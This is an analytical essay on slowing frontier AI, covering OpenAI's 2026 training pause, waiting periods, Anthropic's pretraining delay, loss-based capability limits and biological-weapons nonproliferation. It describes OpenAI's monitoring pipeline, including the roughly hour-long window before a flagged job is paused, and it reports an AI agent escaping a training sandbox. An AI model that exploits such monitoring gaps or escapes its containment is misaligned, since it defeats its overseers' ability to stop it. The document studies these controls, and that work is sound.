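Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and can't reliably stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists it as one of three threats to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists. Terrorists need access to someone's model, which a developer can refuse or at least delay, but a system that causes harm by itself needs only what its developer has already given it, such as tools, passwords and an internet connection.

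Such a danger can therefore arise with no lag, and Toner does not extend her case for adaptation buffers to loss of control. A hospital's offline backups would still help, but the developer, unlike the hospital, can watch a model during training or shut it down.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first worrying tests of Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

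Some of the new controls limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Model-written code must now run in stronger isolation, so that taking over one job does not give access to the internet or to OpenAI's other networks.

Other controls are meant to catch the misbehaviour. OpenAI says its system uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token. If they flag something, larger automated investigators examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

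On that schedule, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. A model skilled at hacking could do a lot in that time, so the isolation has to hold until the model is stopped.

Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. These triggers depend on the model, and OpenAI would have no reason to monitor Astra less if an equally capable open-weight model existed elsewhere.

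But OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", because the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused again in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI was still moving its research to the more secure environments in August, so the second escape is weak evidence about how well the finished controls work, but it shows that two weeks had not been enough to solve the problem.

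### Automated research

AI could also become dangerous inside a lab by speeding up the lab's own research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. If a flawed model does most of the work on its successor, it might pass on the flaw before anyone notices.

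Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many people doubt this forecast.

A diffusion plan helps little here, because planners can't list the flaws to repair or the medicines to stockpile. Faster research would also make the plan's forecasts less reliable, since past lags might be a poor guide to how quickly the next ability would spread.

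Even warning people about automated research is difficult, because the best evidence of the danger may be a description of the methods that cause it. By contrast, Company A can tell a hospital which flaws to fix without explaining how it trained the model that found them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

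Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that labs could publish instead: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Governments could see from these figures that research was speeding up, but the lab would still have to do something about it.

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future models. A ban on all AI help with AI research would be hard to draw up, because AI has helped for years, for example by writing code that filters training data. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

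*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects of a waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Both assume that the wait applies repeatedly as models improve.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
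| AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delays add up across models, but research continues with the previous model during each wait. Suppose the previous model does research two-thirds as fast as the new one. A 60-day wait then delays progress by 20 days, and six such waits delay it by 120 days. If the previous model were nearly as good as the new one, the waits would barely slow research.

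Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so these estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges. Critics think 14 days is far too short in any case. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A 14-day wait could still be useful if staff use it to test the model before they trust it with research. The testing would make the next model safer even if the wait barely delayed it.

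Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. The cap would apply regardless of which model a company used, so officials would not have to judge whether a new model was "significantly" better. For this danger, a company-wide limit may work better than a rule about each model.

### One company's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. No incident prompted it, and its main purpose is to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100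 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

This was a change from August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the crews in the earlier example repair 150 hospitals a month, the extra days would let them reach 10 to 15 more. Even this gain assumes that company B's release is delayed by as much as company A's. If B is working independently, the crews won't reach any more hospitals before its release.

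A delay that hardly changes when the rest of the world has to deal with similar models would be a poor way to slow the field, but it could still make Anthropic's own model much safer. Suppose the company's new protections against theft will be ready in late December. Starting training in January instead of November would then spare the new model's weights several weeks under the old protections. The benefit depends on what Anthropic finishes by January, which the outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company may be able to check.

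Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a substantial sacrifice for one company, but it has little effect on the field because customers can use a competitor's model while they wait.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much slowing is needed. Amodei thinks stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without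 losing to China.

### Shared limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose a way for companies to slow down together. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

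This is a model-based trigger shared by several companies. It addresses the risk in Anthropic's delay that a careful company will lose business to the others while it waits. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

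Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in November, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss measures the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve scientific problems or write code, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

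*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A ban on models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

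Companies could also adapt to the limit by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the wait to find better training methods. Their next models might then be much more capable at the same loss.

Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. A shared limit would need a common set of test passages that the companies keep out of their training data.

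These are good objections to using loss alone, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes as basing limits on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have external auditors working inside the labs check the results. OpenAI already wants its first limit to depend on monitoring, so the two companies may not disagree much.

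Loss has an advantage over training compute, the measure that laws in California and Europe use. When a company finds a more efficient training method, its models' loss falls even if the compute stays the same. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. If Anthropic's count includes all the training that the law counts, those models would each be below the threshold.

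None of these general measures can show whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Labs and governments need a separate test for that, because two models with the same overall score may have learned very different amounts of biology.

### Biological weapons

Diffusion planning applies to biological weapons, since somebody outside the AI lab has to use the model and carry out the attack. But some defences take a long time to develop and deploy. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, even with enormous funding and years of earlier research. Manufacturing and distributing billions of doses took much longer.

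Even a temporary delay in the spread of such an ability could therefore be valuable. In the earlier example, the public-health programme took 24 months and the diffusion lag was five months, which left 19 months without protection. Suppose each of those months carries a 1% chance of a serious attack. The chance of at least one attack before the programme is ready is then 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. If controls on models lengthen the lag by six months, the unprotected period shrinks to 13 months and the chance falls to about 12%.

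The same six-month delay would help hospital software much less if all the repairs would be done within the original five-month lag anyway. Delay helps most when people are still building the defence and can finish it.

Controls on individual models could provide this time, but only until some developer publishes an equally capable model, however careful the others are.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a reason to doubt that the danger is so urgent. Someone who has the information for a biological attack still has many steps to complete, including buying materials, gaining access to specialised equipment and learning practical skills that are hard to write down. Besides screening DNA orders, governments can make those steps harder by tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

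This objection has some merit. If a novice with an excellent AI tutor would still fail in the laboratory, the 1% monthly chance in the example is much too high. Screening might also be ready sooner than a vaccine. But AI could also help an attacker with some of the later steps, for example by diagnosing failed experiments. The case for delaying a model is strongest if tests show that it helps novices with practical work as well as with questions about biology.

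### The dispute over nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small hostile states over the long term. They expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, but for terrorists they rely on denying access.

The proposed chip tracking, weight security and model safeguards each follow an existing kind of control. Governments already track nuclear materials and guard sensitive information, and DNA suppliers can refuse to make known pathogens.

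Even rival countries could agree to control a model that matches a skilled virologist's expertise, because none of them would want terrorists to have it.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. The main training techniques are well known, and hostile states can match the best models within months.

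Hendrycks and colleagues think chips are the equivalent of uranium. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, which takes many advanced chips, and for a criminal who wants to run thousands of copies. It works badly once somebody has published the weights, because a person who needs only one copy can rent a server. Tracking chips could therefore delay the next dangerous model or limit the scale of an attack, but it could not keep a published model from a small group that needs little computing power.

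Kapoor and Narayanan also ask what such controls would do to everyone else. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it

- restricts something because of harm that has not yet happened;
- limits the freedom of people who are not responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of government.

OpenAI's pause in August meets none of these conditions, because the company restricted its own work. The Commerce Department's June controls on two Anthropic models meet at least the last two fairly well, since an executive decision cut off foreign users who had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest intervention.

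Kapoor and Narayanan worry that modest restrictions on AI would grow. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, covering people who knowingly aided a crime. But the FBI's surveillance powers expanded after terrorists began using dynamite. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of AI controls to say in advance whether they would restrict open-weight models or the movement of researchers between countries, because otherwise each improvement in AI could become a reason for another restriction.

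Whether a narrow restriction is worth having depends partly on how long it delays the spread of a dangerous capability compared with how long a defence takes to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most. The lags measured for cyber ability in 2026 support them, since most were four to seven months. A delay that short may be enough if a defence takes three months. If the defence takes two years, the delay still reduces the danger but can't remove it, and governments would need the lasting controls that Hendrycks and colleagues want. There is little good evidence that governments could maintain those controls as training gets cheaper.

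How severe the damage could be also matters. Society can recover from website outages much more easily than from an engineered pandemic, so someone could agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about hacking tools and still want to stop the release of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Governments may not set up the screening and stockpiles that could take the place of restrictions on models, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government would find this difficult. Restrictions make more sense as a way to gain time for a health programme that already has staff and money than as a substitute for one. They look more attractive as a substitute if the screening and stockpiles are unlikely to appear, but they would then have to last indefinitely, which is when they are most likely to fail and do the most harm to liberty.

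A law with that purpose might require developers to test whether the most capable models can help with biological weapons, and bar them from publishing the weights of any model above a set level. The restriction would be precautionary and would limit open developers who had harmed nobody, so it would still meet two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three conditions. But it would leave most open-weight models alone, and Congress could pass it through the normal process, with an expiry date that Congress could vote to extend only if the health programme was late.
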